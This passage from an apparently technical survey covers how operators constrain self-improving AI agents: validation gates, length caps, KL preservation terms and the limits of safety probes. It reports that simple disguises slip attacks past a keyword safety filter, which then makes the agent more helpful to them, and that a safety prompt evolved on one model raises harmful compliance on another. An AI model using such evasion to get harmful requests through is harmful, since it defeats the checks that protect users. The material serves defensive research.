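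An operator can also build the test into the learning process, so that the system keeps only changes that pass. *PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with frozen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. It first improves the agent's prompt. Once that stops helping, the model proposes edits to the code that samples, checks and retries its answers. PACE accepts an edit only if the edited code scores more than two percentage points higher than the current version on a fresh sample of practice questions.

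Across four benchmarks and two models, 271 of the 306 proposed edits ran without errors. PACE accepted 187 of these and rejected 84, of which 80 had brought no improvement. On a test of following precise instructions, the nine-billion-parameter model scored 76.1% with the two-point margin, 75.2% with a five-point margin and 72.3% when PACE accepted every edit. The test had 141 questions, so the validation rule raised the score by about five questions. On general-knowledge questions, the rule raised the score by only 0.6 points.

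The rule only prevents drops in the score it measures. It does not measure distance from a baseline, and it compares each version only with the one before. The first check uses 12 questions, so one more correct answer is enough for an edit to pass, although a fuller evaluation can later undo it.

Such a rule can miss a loss of consistency. In a test with simulated airline customers, the four-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.5% with PACE, but the share of tasks the model completed in all four attempts fell from 12% to 6%, or from six tasks to three. PACE had tried each task only once during validation, so it could not detect this drop.

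Lin and colleagues found that stricter checks on updates halved the rate of harmful ones, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agents then missed a better update 16.5% of the time. The stricter checks did not predict performance on new cases any better (agreement was 56.9% without them and 55.8% with them), so they helped mainly by reducing the number of accepted changes. This still helps an operator who wants to stay near the baseline, and the agents with stricter checks also did better on unfamiliar cases.

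### Capping the amount of text

*Enmo Safety* limits each new clause to 500 characters and the whole prompt to 6,000. It also blocks phrases that weaken safety, such as "always comply". These checks stopped five proposals before any testing, four of them because of their wording. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) rejects updates that add too many examples to the context, and tests the rest on current tasks and recent past ones. An operator could also cap the number of lessons, so that each new one must replace an old one.

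Length caps make the learned text easier for people to review, but there is little evidence that they limit how far the model's behaviour drifts. In the trading tests, SkillOpt produced the shortest learned text of the skill-learning methods but had the largest losses of earlier skills. In *Enmo Safety*, a clause describing the model's tools as available in a sandbox was short enough to pass a length cap, and the wording filter did not catch it.

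### Training a context to keep outputs close

Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) directly enforce closeness to a frozen model in *INTACT*. They train a separate network, an encoder, that takes the model's internal response to a question as input and adds 16 vectors after the question. The frozen model then generates its reasoning and answer. In the first stage of training, the encoder learns to produce vectors that have the same effect as written reasoning steps.

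A second term in the training objective, the preservation term, penalises the encoder for changing the model's predictions. The model writes an answer y with the vectors v in its context, and the training program computes

average over tokens of KL(π(· | x, y so far) ‖ π(· | x, v, y so far)),

where x is the question. The first policy is the model without the vectors, and the second is the model with them. The team multiplies this average by a weight of 0.28 to 0.34, depending on the model, and adds it to the loss.

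The team tested the term on Qwen2.5-3B with GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and three other mathematics tests. The model's weights were the same in every row below.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Average on other tests | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors | 77.6% | 74.6% | 273 |
| Vectors trained without the preservation term | 42.9% | 54.5% | 80 |
| Term computed on reference solutions | 74.0% | 69.1% | 240 |
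| Term computed on answers written without the vectors | 76.2% | 76.2% | 309 |
| Term computed on answers written with the vectors | 78.8% | 75.5% | 246 |

Without the term, the frozen model's answers shrank to 80 tokens and its accuracy fell by almost 35 points, a shift of at least 0.28 nats per answer. Fixing the weights therefore did not stop the model's behaviour from changing. Each version was trained only once, but the usual variation between runs is too small to explain the fall. The term also did not lower the task score here, since the best version scored higher than the model with no vectors.

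Tire and colleagues use the term only in the first stage. In the second, they reward the encoder for correct answers and do not penalize drift. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.0% to 79.7%, and answers shortened from 246 tokens to 145, so the system drifted further with no explicit limit. The method also requires access to the model's internal computations, which most commercial interfaces do not provide.

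### Constraining a prompt search

Operators who can change only ordinary text need a constraint that works on prompts. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), a model analyzes successful answers and lists the parts of the prompt to keep. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) paraphrases each candidate prompt and favors prompts whose answers stay the same across the paraphrases. This makes the system less sensitive to wording, but a prompt's answers can be very consistent and still be far from the baseline's.

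*When Should Agents Remember?* looks at behaviour more directly. It weighs a proposed update's gain on the target task against its failures on tests designed to refute it and the damage it does to earlier successes. These extra tests add to the work of each update.

Mitra and Mahmud tested whether telling the optimiser which answers its last edit had fixed or broken reduces unwanted changes. They did five runs on the hearsay task with this feedback and five without. An average of 3.1 of the 25 practice answers changed in each round with feedback, compared with 5.2 without it. The net gain was almost the same, and accuracy on the test questions fell by 5.3 points with feedback and 5.7 without. The feedback therefore reduced change without visibly worsening task scores, although this was one small experiment.

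None of these four methods penalises KL divergence from a baseline. The agent in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses such a penalty, but it does not search for a prompt. An operator who can see token probabilities could add the penalty to a prompt search by reducing each prompt's task score by β times its estimated divergence from the baseline.

Suppose prompt A scores 72% and moves the policy by 3 nats, while prompt B scores 70% and moves it by 0.5 nats. With a penalty β of 0.01 per nat, A's penalised score is 0.69 and B's is 0.695, so the search picks B even though its task score is two points lower. The safety probes would still need their own limit, because the average divergence can be low even when behaviour changes seriously on rare inputs.

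### What a passed test leaves open

An adapted system can pass every probe and still fail on some similar inputs. If an agent deletes no files without permission in 400 probes, the true rate of unauthorized deletions on similar inputs could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to inputs unlike the probes.

Attackers can look for those inputs. The keyword rules that *Enmo Safety* uses to recognise dangerous requests flagged 38.7% of attacks as originally written but only 0.4% after simple disguises. When no rule flagged a request, the system added instructions to be more helpful. As a result, disguised attacks on agents did more harm with the safety system than without it.

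A result for one model may not hold for another either. The safety prompt that *Enmo Safety* evolved on Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the success rate of harmful requests on GPT-5.3-Codex from 1.3% to 10.7%. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but the rate rose on every harmful-request benchmark. An operator who changes the model therefore needs a new baseline.

Tests also cannot show what happens in sessions longer than those tested. Zhao and colleagues followed learning agents for up to 800 steps and note that deployed agents may run much longer. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent collapsed suddenly, and a shorter test would have missed it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking an update when the system accepts it and again when the system uses it. An operator can do this by running safety probes on copies of live sessions. The operator can also end or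 reset any session that runs longer than the longest one tested.
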